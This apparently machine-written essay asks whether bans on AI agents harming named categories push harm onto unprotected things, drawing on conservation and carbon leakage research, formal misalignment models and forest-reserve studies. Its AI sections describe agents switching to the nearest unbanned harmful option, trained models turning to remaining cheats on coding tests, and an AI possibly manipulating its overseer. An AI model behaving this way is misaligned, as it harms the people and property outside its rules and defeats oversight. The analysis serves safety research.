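# Do Category Bans on AI Agents Move Harm to Unprotected Neighbours? Evidence from Leakage in Conservation and Climate Policy

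## What does it mean for a prohibition to leak?

A prohibition protects only what it names, so the harm may move to something similar outside it that would serve the same purpose. Researchers in climate and conservation policy call this leakage. According to Bastos Lima, Persson and Meyfroidt (2019), in *Leakage and boosting effects in environmental governance*, the term entered the climate literature in the mid-1990s to describe how one region's emission cuts affect emissions in regions that make none. It later spread to forestry and land use. The same thing could happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, placing orders or deleting files. One way to restrain such an agent is to forbid it to harm a named category, but like a nature reserve, that ban leaves whatever is outside it unprotected.

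In an invented example, a company tells an AI agent to free 100 GB of storage on a shared disk and forbids it to delete any file tagged "protected". Without the rule, the agent would have deleted 60 GB of tagged files and 40 GB of untagged ones. With the rule, it deletes no tagged files. The tagged files are the protected category, the class of things the rule forbids the agent to harm. The untagged files are its unprotected neighbours, which lie outside the category but can serve the agent's purpose in its place.

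Leakage is harm outside a rule's scope that the rule itself causes, by displacing activity from inside its scope. The leakage rate puts a number on it:

leakage rate = (rise in harm outside the rule's scope) ÷ (fall in harm inside it)

Both parts of the ratio are differences from what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual). Here the fall inside is 60 GB. If the agent still frees its full 100 GB, now all from untagged files, it deletes 60 GB more of them than it would have without the rule, and the rate is 60/60, or 100%. If it gives up after 55 GB, the rise outside is 15 GB and the rate is 15/60, or 25%. The rule might also make the agent hold back across the whole disk, so that it deletes only 30 GB of untagged files, 10 GB fewer than without the rule. The rate is then −10/60, or about −17%. A negative rate means that the rule lowers harm just outside its scope as well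 as inside, which is called blockage.

The lower rates come with less finished work. An agent that stops at 55 GB has done about half its job, unless it finds the remaining space harmlessly, for example by compressing files.

The easiest mistake is to blame the rule for all 100 GB of untagged files in the deletion log, when the agent would have deleted 40 GB of them anyway. It is also a mistake to read an absence of leakage as success. A rule against something the agent was never going to do cannot leak, because it displaces nothing (the fall inside is zero, so the ratio is undefined), but it has no benefit either. For this reason, Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, call for a second look at conservation projects that report almost no lost production. Such a project may have dealt with leakage well, or it may have changed very little.

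Carbon accounting uses the same ratio. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. An earlier IPCC report, *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* (2000), warned that the flows may be large and predictable, so the word "leakage" can mislead by suggesting something small and accidental.

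### What counts as leakage

In *Focus on leakage and spillovers*, Meyfroidt, Börner and colleagues (2020) set three tests for leakage in the strict sense. The intervention must have caused the outside change, the change must be in the same variable that the intervention targeted, and it must work against the intervention's aim. Where the causal link is not firm, they suggest speaking only of displacement. The deletion log alone would support only a claim of displacement.

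Under their definition, harm can leak to other places, actors, land uses or commodities. Leakage between commodities is most like what a category ban on an AI agent might produce, because the harm can move from one category to another without crossing a border.

Applying the same-variable test requires knowing what a rule is for, which can be unclear. If the company wants to avoid losing data in general and tagged files as a rough guide to what matters, the extra 60 GB of deletions defeats its purpose. But it may have wanted to keep only the tagged files, perhaps for legal reasons, and regard the rest as expendable. Meyfroidt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in land use, where people may disagree politically about what a policy targets. Either way, the loss counts when assessing whether a ban lowers total harm. If the untagged files are worthless to everyone, that loss will be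 valued at zero.

Blockage has no settled name. Fuller, Ondei and colleagues (2019) use that word in *First, do no harm*, which found blockage more often than leakage around protected areas that had slowed deforestation. Bastos Lima and colleagues prefer "boosting effect", and cite a case from Brazil in which the government listed municipalities with high deforestation and clearing then fell both there and in neighbouring municipalities. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, call a spillover of emission cuts "negative leakage", which matches the sign of the ratio, but the IPCC report of 2000 calls a beneficial spillover "positive leakage". A reader who doesn't check which convention each work uses can mistake a beneficial spillover for a harmful one. Ramírez-Mejía, Zinngrebe and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Land-use spillovers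 from environmental policy interventions* and found that researchers still define and measure spillovers inconsistently.

### Counting damage instead of gigabytes

Harm-weighted leakage is the leakage rate measured by the damage done rather than by the amount of activity moved. For example, losing a gigabyte of someone's thesis data usually does more damage than losing a gigabyte of old installers, though both take up the same disk space.

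In the earlier outcome where the agent shifts all 60 GB onto untagged files, harm-weighted leakage depends on how much those files are worth. If each gigabyte of tagged files counts as one unit of value and untagged files are worth half as much, the rule saves 60 units but causes a loss of 30, so harm-weighted leakage is 50%. If untagged files are worth twice as much as tagged ones, the rule saves 60 units but causes a loss of 120. Harm-weighted leakage is then 200%, and the company would have lost less without the rule.

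| Untagged files deleted (40 GB without the rule) | Leakage rate | Harm-weighted, untagged worth half | Harm-weighted, untagged worth double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 100% | 50% | 200% |
| 55 GB | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 30 GB | −17% | −8% | −33% |

If each group of files has a single value per gigabyte, harm-weighted leakage is the leakage rate multiplied by the ratio of the untagged files' value to the tagged files' value. The rule does net damage when this product exceeds 100%. At a leakage rate of 25%, that would require the untagged files to be worth more than four times as much per gigabyte as the tagged ones. The calculation should use the value of the untagged files the agent turns to because of the rule, which may differ a good deal from the average. If the agent clears out the obvious junk first, for example, the 40 GB it would have deleted anyway are worth little and the next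 60 GB are worth more.

Balmford and colleagues compared two hypothetical restoration programmes that displace the same share of production but probably have opposite net effects on wildlife. Each turns 1,000 square kilometres of farmland back into natural habitat. The calculations are deliberately simple, and they assume rather than measure 100% displacement, meaning that farmers elsewhere replace the whole of the lost crop. In the first programme, the land grows soy in Brazil. The replacement soy comes mainly from Argentina, the United States, Paraguay, Uruguay and China, and the damage there is probably smaller than the gain in Brazil. In the second, the land is British and grows wheat, barley and oilseed rape. Britain then imports more, mostly from countries with richer wildlife, and the damage abroad is likely to be much larger than the gain at home. About 40% of that damage falls on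 Australia, through oilseed rape.

Some researchers build the weight into the calculation. Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, reproduce a widely used formula for logging restrictions. It multiplies the displaced harvest by the carbon footprint of harvesting in the forest left open to loggers, divided by the footprint of harvesting in the forest now closed to them. In the storage case, the corresponding weight is the value of untagged files relative to tagged ones.

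The two measures can differ considerably. Schulte, Lauri and colleagues (2025), in *Global forest carbon leakage and substitution effect potentials*, modelled changes in Swedish logging and found leakage of 40–60% when they counted wood harvested and 50–80% when they counted forest carbon. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025), in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, call harvest leakage a poor proxy for carbon leakage. In their model, harvest leakage is nearly always positive, yet some project designs produce negative carbon leakage. A fixed conversion rate between timber and carbon could not turn a positive number into a negative one, so the simple multiplication is only a teaching device. A serious estimate has to value the actual changes.

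Emissions figures avoid much of this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. A carbon leakage rate is therefore close to a harm-weighted one, and a rate above 100% means the policy raises global emissions. The IPCC cites one model with results from 25% to 130%, depending on its assumptions, but gives reasons to think the top of that range is unlikely in practice.

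### Who moves the harm

The storage case is an example of activity-shifting leakage, in which the restricted actor does the same thing elsewhere. The rule closes off one set of files, and the same agent turns to another. The IPCC's example from 2000 is a project that fences off a forest without giving the people who farmed or logged there another way to make a living, so they clear the land next to it.

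Market leakage occurs when a restriction raises the price of a product and other actors expand the harmful activity in response. When the US government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, the annual timber harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet, according to figures quoted by Balmford and colleagues. Softwood harvests rose by 1.7 billion board-feet elsewhere in North America, where loggers were not under the restriction. That is a leakage rate of roughly 80%, measured by timber volume.

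In a hypothetical version with AI agents, the company charges its departments for disk space and raises the charge when space runs short. One department's agent obeys the new rule and frees less space, so the charge goes up. Unrestricted agents in other departments then delete more of their own files to save money. An audit of the restricted agent would find nothing wrong. Filewod and McCarney make the general point that activity-shifting is the easier kind of leakage to track, because the investigator knows who the restricted actors are and can watch them.

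### What leakage is not

In computing, "leak" usually means that information has escaped. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, scores AI agents on whether they reveal private information that an outsider could use against the person they represent. Data leaks of this kind are unrelated to displacement, although the same word appears in papers about AI agents.

A plain breach differs from leakage because the harm falls inside the protected category, as when the agent deletes a tagged file. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) studies breaches across 1,800 runs in 16 operational domains. It examines how often agents cause effects that they had no authority to cause, and whether they do so because they have lost track of their constraints. Such results are useful for judging obedience, but they cannot reveal leakage, because an agent can obey a rule fully and still leak at 100%. A safety test that counts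 only deleted tagged files would give the agent in the storage case a perfect score, whatever it did to the rest of the disk.

Leakage also overlaps with what AI researchers call a side effect, a change an agent causes that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. That harm is a side effect but not leakage, because no rule displaced it. If a rule forbids the robot to break vases and the robot scrapes along the wall instead, the damage to the wall is both a side effect and leakage. The deleted files in the storage case are harder to class as side effects, because the agent's task was to free space and deleting something is the ordinary way to do that.

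Amodei and colleagues worried that a list of prohibited harms would be incomplete. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase if she thinks of it in advance, but a room holds many other things the robot might damage, and listing them all may not be feasible. Leakage adds a further worry, that each new entry on the list may push the agent towards harming whatever is still unlisted. The reasons an optimizing agent might do this are theoretical.

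The ban on deleting tagged files is a blacklist, a rule that permits everything except what it lists. Designers can instead use a whitelist, which permits only what it lists, as when the company lets the agent delete files only from one temporary folder. They can also use an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score on its objective for any change it makes to the world relative to a baseline. The baseline is the state or course of events with which the penalty compares the agent's effects, such as the disk as it would be if the agent did nothing.

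To judge any of these constraints, we need to know how much harm it moves and whether the place the harm moves to matters more or less than the place it left. Researchers have estimated the amount many times for forests and carbon, but the relative damage less often. Direct measurements of either appear to be scarce for AI agents, so claims about these agents rest for now mostly on theory and analogy with the environmental cases.

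## Why would an AI agent shift harm onto what is left unprotected?

An agent with limited resources has a reason to take from anything its goal leaves out, because the loss doesn't count against the goal and the agent can use whatever it takes to pursue it. A ban on harming one category removes one source of resources. Whether the agent then takes more from other sources depends largely on how much it is trying to obtain.

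### Attributes the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this shift mathematically. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something people value. Utility, a single number for how good the state is, rises with every attribute. Because the attributes compete for resources, a cost function also rises with every attribute, and states whose cost exceeds a limit are impossible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

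The human in the model cannot write down everything she values, so she gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of the L attributes she cares about. The robot changes the world step by step to raise that objective as high as resources allow. It leaves the other attributes out of its calculation and does not aim to reduce them.

Theorem 1 states that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute k is still above its minimum. Lowering k slightly would free resources, because cost rises with every attribute, and would not change the value of the objective, which does not mention k. The robot could then use those resources to raise a mentioned attribute j slightly, reaching an affordable state that scores higher. So it cannot have settled on the original state. The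 argument works however much people value k and however little they care about the extra j.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since people might gain more from the mentioned attributes than they lose on the rest. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is bad. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. More precisely, for any level of utility, the states that the cost function allows and that provide at least that much utility must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity. If this holds, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute will eventually reduce utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, the guarantee does not apply to at least one incomplete objective. Diminishing returns are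 the typical reason for the condition to hold: the more there is of an attribute, the less another unit is worth relative to its cost.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls as the system increasingly sacrifices diversity and well-being. Choosing any other two of the four goals would also have ended in a loss.

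### When a ban displaces harm

Theorem 1 explains why an agent would harm things nobody mentioned, but it doesn't show leakage, which requires the rule itself to worsen the harm outside it. In this model, banning an agent from lowering an attribute amounts to raising that attribute's minimum to its present level. The proof still applies to the other unmentioned attributes, so they end up at their minimums with or without the ban.

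An invented example shows the difference. A task A, a protected good P and its unprotected neighbour N share 30 units of a resource, starting with 10 each. Total value is √A + √P + √N, so each extra unit given to any one of them adds less value than the one before. The equal split gives a total of 9.49, the highest possible with 30 units.

One agent maximizes A without limit. With no rule, it takes everything, and total value drops to 5.48. If a rule protects P, the agent takes only N's 10 units and total value is 7.63, a clear improvement. The agent uses up N either way, so the ban displaces no harm and the leakage rate is zero.

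Another agent needs only 18 units of A and draws equally on P and N to get them. With no rule, it takes 4 units from each, which leaves a total value of 9.14. With P protected, it takes all 8 units from N and the total falls to 8.82, so in this case the ban makes things worse. The 4 units saved in P are taken from N instead, so the leakage rate is 100%.

| Agent | Rule | A | P | N | Total value |
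|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes A | None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5.48 |
| Maximizes A | P protected | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7.63 |
| Needs A = 18 | None | 18 | 6 | 6 | 9.14 |
| Needs A = 18 | P protected | 18 | 10 | 2 | 8.82 |

A ban can help with exhaustion while causing displacement. The agent with the modest target is much less destructive than the other, but it is the one whose harm the ban moves, because it would otherwise have left part of N alone.

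The ban does net damage in this case because it concentrates the harm on N. The 4 units saved in P are worth 0.71, while the 4 extra units taken from N are worth 1.04, since N is by then running low. Harm-weighted leakage is therefore about 145%. If people valued P more than 1.45 times as much as N, the same ban would raise total value despite complete leakage. If the agent would otherwise have taken all 8 units from P, the ban would only move the loss from P to N, and the total would be 8.82 either way.

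The ban's effect also depends on the size of the target. In this example, the ban lowers total value for targets above 10 and up to about 27 units (above 20, the agent also falls short of its target). For higher targets the ban helps, because without it the agent would leave almost nothing of either good.

Leakage can also be temporary. Suppose the agent that maximizes A works slowly, taking one unit a day, alternating between P and N. After eight days without the ban, P and N would have 6 units each. With the ban, the agent would take only from N, leaving 10 units in P and 2 in N, the same figures as for the agent with the target of 18. The leakage rate measured that day would be 100%. By day 20, N would be empty with or without the ban, and the rate would be zero.

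Many of the jobs people give AI agents end once a target is met, such as freeing 100 GB of disk space. For a single job like this, displacement seems the more pressing worry. How much to expect depends on how easily the unprotected neighbour can replace the protected thing, which economists measure with elasticities.

### How far the model can be trusted

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but objects that the compactness condition in Theorem 2 is in one way too weak. It guarantees disaster only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in practice there may be a floor. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally and start with 2 units of each. An agent that maximizes only happiness wipes out the beauty but ends with about 4.25 units of happiness, slightly more than the original total of 4. The condition is also too strong,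 because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Theorem 2 therefore does not cover the 30-unit example, where total value can never drop below zero, although the agent that maximizes A obviously does harm.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximizing the incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The 30-unit example meets the condition. With N at zero, the highest possible total is 7.75, reached by giving 15 units each to A and P, which is well below the starting 9.49. This condition is more useful to someone writing a rule, because she may be able to judge whether the world could lose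 all of an unlisted thing and still be better off than today. A company, for example, probably couldn't lose all the untagged files on its disk and still be better off.

Neth also notes that the model covers only objectives that leave attributes out, which he calls subset proxies because they are simplified stand-ins for what people value. An objective might instead include everything but weigh it wrongly, or track something that is merely correlated with what people want. This is a real limit but a mild objection here, because a category ban also leaves something out when it names P and does not name N. Neth thinks subset proxies are worth studying because people often cannot measure everything they care about. He also shows that Theorem 1 extends to some objectives that track correlates, since its proof does not require people to value the attributes the objective includes.

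An agent can still do harm when its objective includes everything people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They assumed that the possible states are bounded and looked at those on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They proved that for every state on the frontier, however little people value it, some objective of this kind ranks it above every other possible state. An agent that optimizes that objective with enough power will end up there. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

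The same thing can happen with the 30 units. Suppose the agent's objective gives 2 points for each unit of A and 1 point for each unit of P or N. The objective now includes all three, but the agent gains a point for every unit it moves from P or N to A, so it puts all 30 in A. The total value is 5.48, no better than if the objective had ignored P and N.

An objective can match human values on nearly every outcome and still fail. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. Its objective scores three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. The researchers proved that if a world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, only an exact match with human values is sure to rule out such an objective. In a continuous world,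 agreement within any margin of error is not enough if it covers less than all of the states.

These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the objective they constructed for the continuous case as not particularly natural. When an objective mentions every attribute, the worst outcome is also usually out of reach, because the agent still ends up on the frontier. No such objective would leave A, P and N all at zero.

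Their result concerns weights. An agent can trade away something that counts for little in its objective, but if it obeys a ban, it cannot trade away what the ban protects. If a rule protected both P and N, no choice of weights would put them at risk, but the agent would get nothing done because all 30 units are already in use.

### Holding things still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective is safe if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly where it is and the objective values the mentioned attributes as people do, given the present level of the rest. Then nothing changes except what the objective measures, so any gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. Practical impact penalties are meant to approximate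 this by discouraging change in general.

They also consider a human who checks on the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new objective or switch it off. Checking alone does not protect her from the worst case, in which the robot destroys a great deal of something its objective leaves out, for a trivial gain, before she can react. Her safest choice is therefore to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it.

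The guarantee holds again if the robot does not change the world too fast and is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to use the resources elsewhere. The human can then name the attributes that currently give people the most extra utility per unit of cost. For small enough changes, the robot adds more value than it takes from the other attributes. Before the robot gets far, she works out which attributes now matter most and updates the objective. Repeating this steadily improves the outcome, although progress can stall short of the best possible state. If the robot also holds unmentioned attributes fixed, and she names the most and least valuable attributes each time, the process does reach the best state. All of this requires that the robot not interfere with her ability to change its objective.

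Neth persuasively objects that, to choose the right attributes for this remedy, the human has to know how much each one matters at every step. Someone who could measure that would hardly need a simplified objective. He suggests a less ambitious rule of letting the agent optimize until things get worse and then stopping it. Even that depends on noticing the damage in time, but it may show up late, and it may be unclear whether the agent caused it.

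People usually update a category ban by adding an entry to the list whenever the agent harms something new. This can limit the damage if the agent works slowly and someone is watching N. In the 30-unit example, protecting N as well after four days would leave it with 6 units instead of 2, and the task would stop at 14 units instead of 18. The approach works less well when there are many possible neighbours and nobody knows which one the agent will harm next.

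### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how a list of penalized actions might keep growing without ever being complete. If designers penalize the action an agent considers best, its next best option may be the most similar action that avoids the penalty.

The entry illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it thinks of building a separate machine to do it, then of paying humans to, and later of advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough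 to think of an option just outside the latest rule.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern. First, the agent must be searching for anything that meets some criterion, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designers to describe all those neighbours. They could check every square in noughts and crosses for a near-equivalent of the centre, but they could not check every chemical that might act like heroin. Third, the designers must be unable to tell the agent exactly what is valuable. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program does not need endless patches because its programmers can define checkmate precisely.

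The storage agent from the earlier example fits this description fairly well. It will consider any way of freeing 100 GB. Its domain is less open-ended than chemistry because the company could list every file on the disk, but the company probably cannot say what each file is worth.

Arbital also draws a parallel with people, who often switch from a newly outlawed but profitable practice to a very similar legal one when they expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law. Trained models have behaved similarly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), models that were blocked from some ways of cheating on coding tests turned to the ways that still earned a reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that closing loopholes one by one in simulated regulations steered a model towards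 subtler ones. In both studies, though, further training rewarded the models for finding the next loophole, unlike an agent that merely reads a new rule before starting a job.

The argument gives a reason to expect that the agent's next choice will serve its goal nearly as well as the blocked one, but whether that choice is also harmful depends on what else is available. If compressing files frees almost as much space as deleting them, the storage agent may respond to a ban on deletion by harmlessly compressing files instead, and the leakage rate will be low. The argument is most worrying where the harmful options all share the feature that makes them effective, as the happiness drugs do.

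A commenter on the Arbital page raised a different doubt. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI to maximize something minus a list of exceptions, because he agreed that such a design looked doomed. He expected reasonable developers to choose designs that do not maximize an explicitly defined goal. The reply was that advanced agents of any design would probably search a large space for the best option at some point, which is enough for the problem to return. The exchange did not settle the question, which bears directly on today's agents because they learn much of their behaviour from examples and do not work from a written formula.

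Arbital concludes that designers should use whitelists. An agent restricted to approved strategies cannot switch to a neighbouring strategy that the designers did not ban, whereas a blacklist leaves it more such options as it becomes more capable.

### Learning what the bans have in common

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed another solution, which is to treat the rules as examples. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the list of rules gets longer. From a few of these rules, the robot could infer the general behaviour they are meant to prevent and stop breaking vases of any colour. Armstrong pointed out that even the rule about white vases takes some learning, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in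 any place and any light.

The broader hope is that an AI given rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people could work out for itself that it should not imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether this was possible and worried that the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

If a ban did work, it would also protect things it does not name. This is blockage, the opposite of leakage. The same list of forbidden categories could produce either, depending on how the agent interprets it.

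An earlier discussion of this idea on Arbital is pessimistic. A few examples may not be enough to convey what people mean by "do this, but not in some weird, worthless way", though people expect them to be, because a simple word can have a very complicated boundary. For example, the set of molecules that are "poisonous" to humans has an extremely irregular shape. If "harmful" is like that, a handful of bans will not define it, and the agent will find cases where its guess about what counts as harmful differs from what the designers intended.

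So the dispute is largely about whether the intended rule is simpler than the wrong ones. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader pointed out that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their examples, which should favour "don't break vases" over a rule with an exception for each colour. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simple one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler account of its goal than anything they had in mind. Armstrong agreed with that reply and added that he no longer really believed in the post. A third reader thought the vase rules were unrealistically narrow, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the blue ones.

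An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives Armstrong's idea some support. During training, the researchers penalized a language model whenever they caught it cheating by earning its reward without really solving the problem. They then tested it on two sets of programming problems it had not trained on. As they increased the training penalty, its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other, so the restriction had spread beyond the training tasks. But the model was still avoiding the same offence, which is closer to extending a rule about white vases to blue ones than to inferring from the rule about the cat that it must not imprison children.

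## Do protected forests push clearing next door?

Satellite records suggest that most protected forests do not push clearing next door. Where reserves slow clearing inside their borders, clearing just outside is usually no faster than in the wider region, and often slower. However, one study found the pattern expected from leakage around almost half of its reserves. Most of this research would also miss clearing that moved much more than 10 km.

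Leakage would not be surprising, since the people who wanted the protected land still need somewhere to farm, graze cattle or cut timber, and clearing is often legal just across the boundary.

### The Peruvian Amazon, three times over

*Land-use allocation protects the Peruvian Amazon* (Oliveira, Asner and colleagues, 2007) is an early report of leakage. It used satellite images to map forest loss in Peru from 1999 to 2005. Deforestation averaged 645 square kilometres a year, with only 1–2% in natural protected areas. Clearing fell inside newly restricted logging concessions, forests the government had set aside for legal timber production, and rose around them. Paulo Oliveira, the lead author, called this leakage a concern in ENN's *Puru's Good Land Use Choices Helping Rainforest*.

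In 2008, the ecologists Robert Ewers and Ana Rodrigues used the Peruvian case to warn that leakage can make a reserve look more effective than it is, the environmental news site Mongabay reported. Suppose clearing falls from 10 hectares a year to 6 inside a concession and rises from 10 to 14 on a similar area outside. Someone who compares the two areas afterwards sees a gap of 8 hectares a year and may credit it all to the restriction, although total clearing is still 20 hectares a year.

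Clearing may also have risen around the concessions for unrelated reasons, such as a new road. Duke Center for International Development's *Surprising Impacts* describes a later study of 525 concessions, about 90% of all those in Peru. The researchers used data from a longer period and compared changes in the concessions with changes at control sites elsewhere. They concluded that the concessions, if anything, reduced forest loss. "If anything" suggests a small effect, which would leave little clearing to displace, but the finding doesn't cover the land next to the concessions.

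The newest study of the region found the opposite of leakage around reserves. Paredes and Eckhardt (2026), in *Causal inference in conservation policy*, compared land on either side of legal boundaries, using forest-loss data for 2001–2023. At the 14 reserves created before 2001, land just inside the boundary lost 1.3 to 2.8 fewer hectares of forest per square kilometre than land in the surrounding buffer zone. The buffer zones lost 1.1 to 1.5 fewer hectares per square kilometre than the land beyond them.

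This is weaker evidence of blockage than it looks, because each Peruvian reserve's master plan sets out what people may do in the buffer zone. The lower forest loss there may come from this second, milder restriction. Leakage could also make the buffer zones look more successful than they were, because if farmers moved from them to the land just beyond, the difference in forest loss between the two would grow. Households in the buffer zones also had lower incomes and spent less, particularly near the most strictly protected reserves.

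Paredes and Eckhardt found that reserves created between 2006 and 2018 had no significant effect on clearing in their first years. A study that looks for leakage soon after a reserve opens may therefore find none only because the reserve has not yet changed anything.

### How often reserves leak

The largest count comes from the 2019 review by Fuller and colleagues, which covered 3,398 protected areas, most of them in moist tropical and subtropical forest. They compared clearing in each reserve and on the land beside it with a baseline from the wider landscape. In 2,575 cases, the reserve had less clearing than the baseline. The land next to these reserves had more clearing than the baseline in 11.8% of cases (leakage), less in 54.8% (blockage), and no detectable difference in 33.4%.

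These percentages count every reserve equally, whatever its size, so they do not measure how many hectares of clearing moved. A single very large dataset can also largely determine them. *A Global Analysis of Deforestation in Moist Tropical Forest Protected Areas* (Spracklen, Kalamandeen and colleagues, 2015) had already covered 3,376 reserves, almost as many as the whole review. The review may therefore rest largely on that one set of reserves, although the similar totals do not prove it. If so, its findings come mostly from one large comparison rather than from many independent studies that agree.

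Spracklen and colleagues measured forest loss from 2000 to 2012 in bands around each reserve, out to 15 km from the boundary. The first kilometre outside lost forest more slowly than the bands further out, with a median of 0.25% a year compared with up to 0.34%. If reserves had pushed clearing over the border, that kilometre should have lost forest fastest. The median in the first kilometre inside the boundary was 0.15%.

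But they thought the slower loss near reserves probably reflected remoteness rather than blockage, because people tend to clear less forest far from roads and settlements. This is a problem for the 54.8% figure, since a remote reserve could have less clearing around it than the wider landscape even if its legal status had no effect on its neighbours. Remoteness could also hide leakage if some clearing moved next door but the total there stayed below the regional average.

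Lui and Coomes looked at each site more closely in a smaller study, *Tropical nature reserves are losing their buffer zones*. They examined 60 reserves, 20 each in Africa, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and compared the 10 km around each one with its interior and with the landscape 10 to 25 km away. On average, people cleared 0.073% of the land a year inside the reserves, 0.29% in the surrounding 10 km and 0.32% in the wider landscape. The last two rates did not differ significantly.

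Only five sites, all in Africa, had the pattern Lui and Coomes expected from leakage, in which clearing peaks near the reserve boundary and declines both inside and outside it. Twelve more had high clearing in most of the surrounding rings but no conclusive pattern. At three of the five sites (Kakamega, Lac Télé and Lopé), clearing inside the reserve was not consistently below the landscape average, so it is unclear whether the reserve had stopped any clearing that could have moved elsewhere.

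Recent regional studies also found more blockage than leakage. In the Gran Chaco, a heavily deforested region of Argentina, Paraguay and Bolivia, *Only one-third of protected areas in the Chaco effectively curb woodland loss* (Huais et al., 2025) found that leakage was rare and that many reserves reduced clearing around them. This held across countries, levels of government and reserve sizes. A second study led by Fuller, *Protected-area planning in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), examined 91 state-run reserves created between 2005 and 2016. According to Mongabay, these reserves "overwhelmingly" blocked clearing nearby.

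### Fifty-five suspicious cases

Ford and colleagues (2020) reported much less reassuring results in *Deforestation leakage undermines conservation value of tropical and subtropical forest protected areas*. They studied 120 reserves in the Americas, Africa and Asia from 2001 to 2017, using statistically matched unprotected areas as controls. In 55 cases (46%), the zone around the reserve lost forest faster than both the reserve and the controls.

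In 43 of the 55, the extra forest loss in the surrounding 10 km was greater than the loss avoided inside the reserve, compared with what the researchers would have expected without protection. If all of that extra loss was clearing displaced by the reserve, the leakage rate was above 100%.

A rate above 100% is possible if, for example, displaced farmers need more land to grow the same crop on poorer soil. But a reserve cannot usually displace more activity than it stops, so finding such rates in most of the flagged cases suggests that something else was adding to the clearing. Lui and Coomes point out that governments often place reserves on high, steep or remote land, so the land outside may be easier to reach and lose more forest even without the reserve. Matching removes this problem only if the controls resemble the surrounding zone as well as the reserve.

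A reserve can also cause extra clearing without displacing any. Pfeifer, Burgess and colleagues (2012), in *Protected Areas*, note that people who fear losing land to conservation may expand their fields to secure a claim to it. The rule causes the harm from this "defensive farming", but it is not leakage in the strict sense, because nobody moved it from inside the reserve.

Ford and colleagues compared how irreplaceable each reserve and its surrounding zone were as habitat for threatened amphibians, birds and mammals, meaning roughly how hard it would be to protect the same species elsewhere. In 50 of the 55 cases, the surrounding zone was more irreplaceable than the reserve. Clearing that moved there would probably do more damage per hectare, so even a leakage rate well below 100% could cancel the benefit to wildlife.

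### East Africa and the choice of yardstick

Pfeifer and colleagues assessed 423 East African protected areas between 2001 and 2009. As a background rate, they used the 9.3% loss of evergreen forest outside protected land over that period. Forest near many protected areas shrank faster than this, including in the first kilometre outside 16 national parks and 67 forest reserves.

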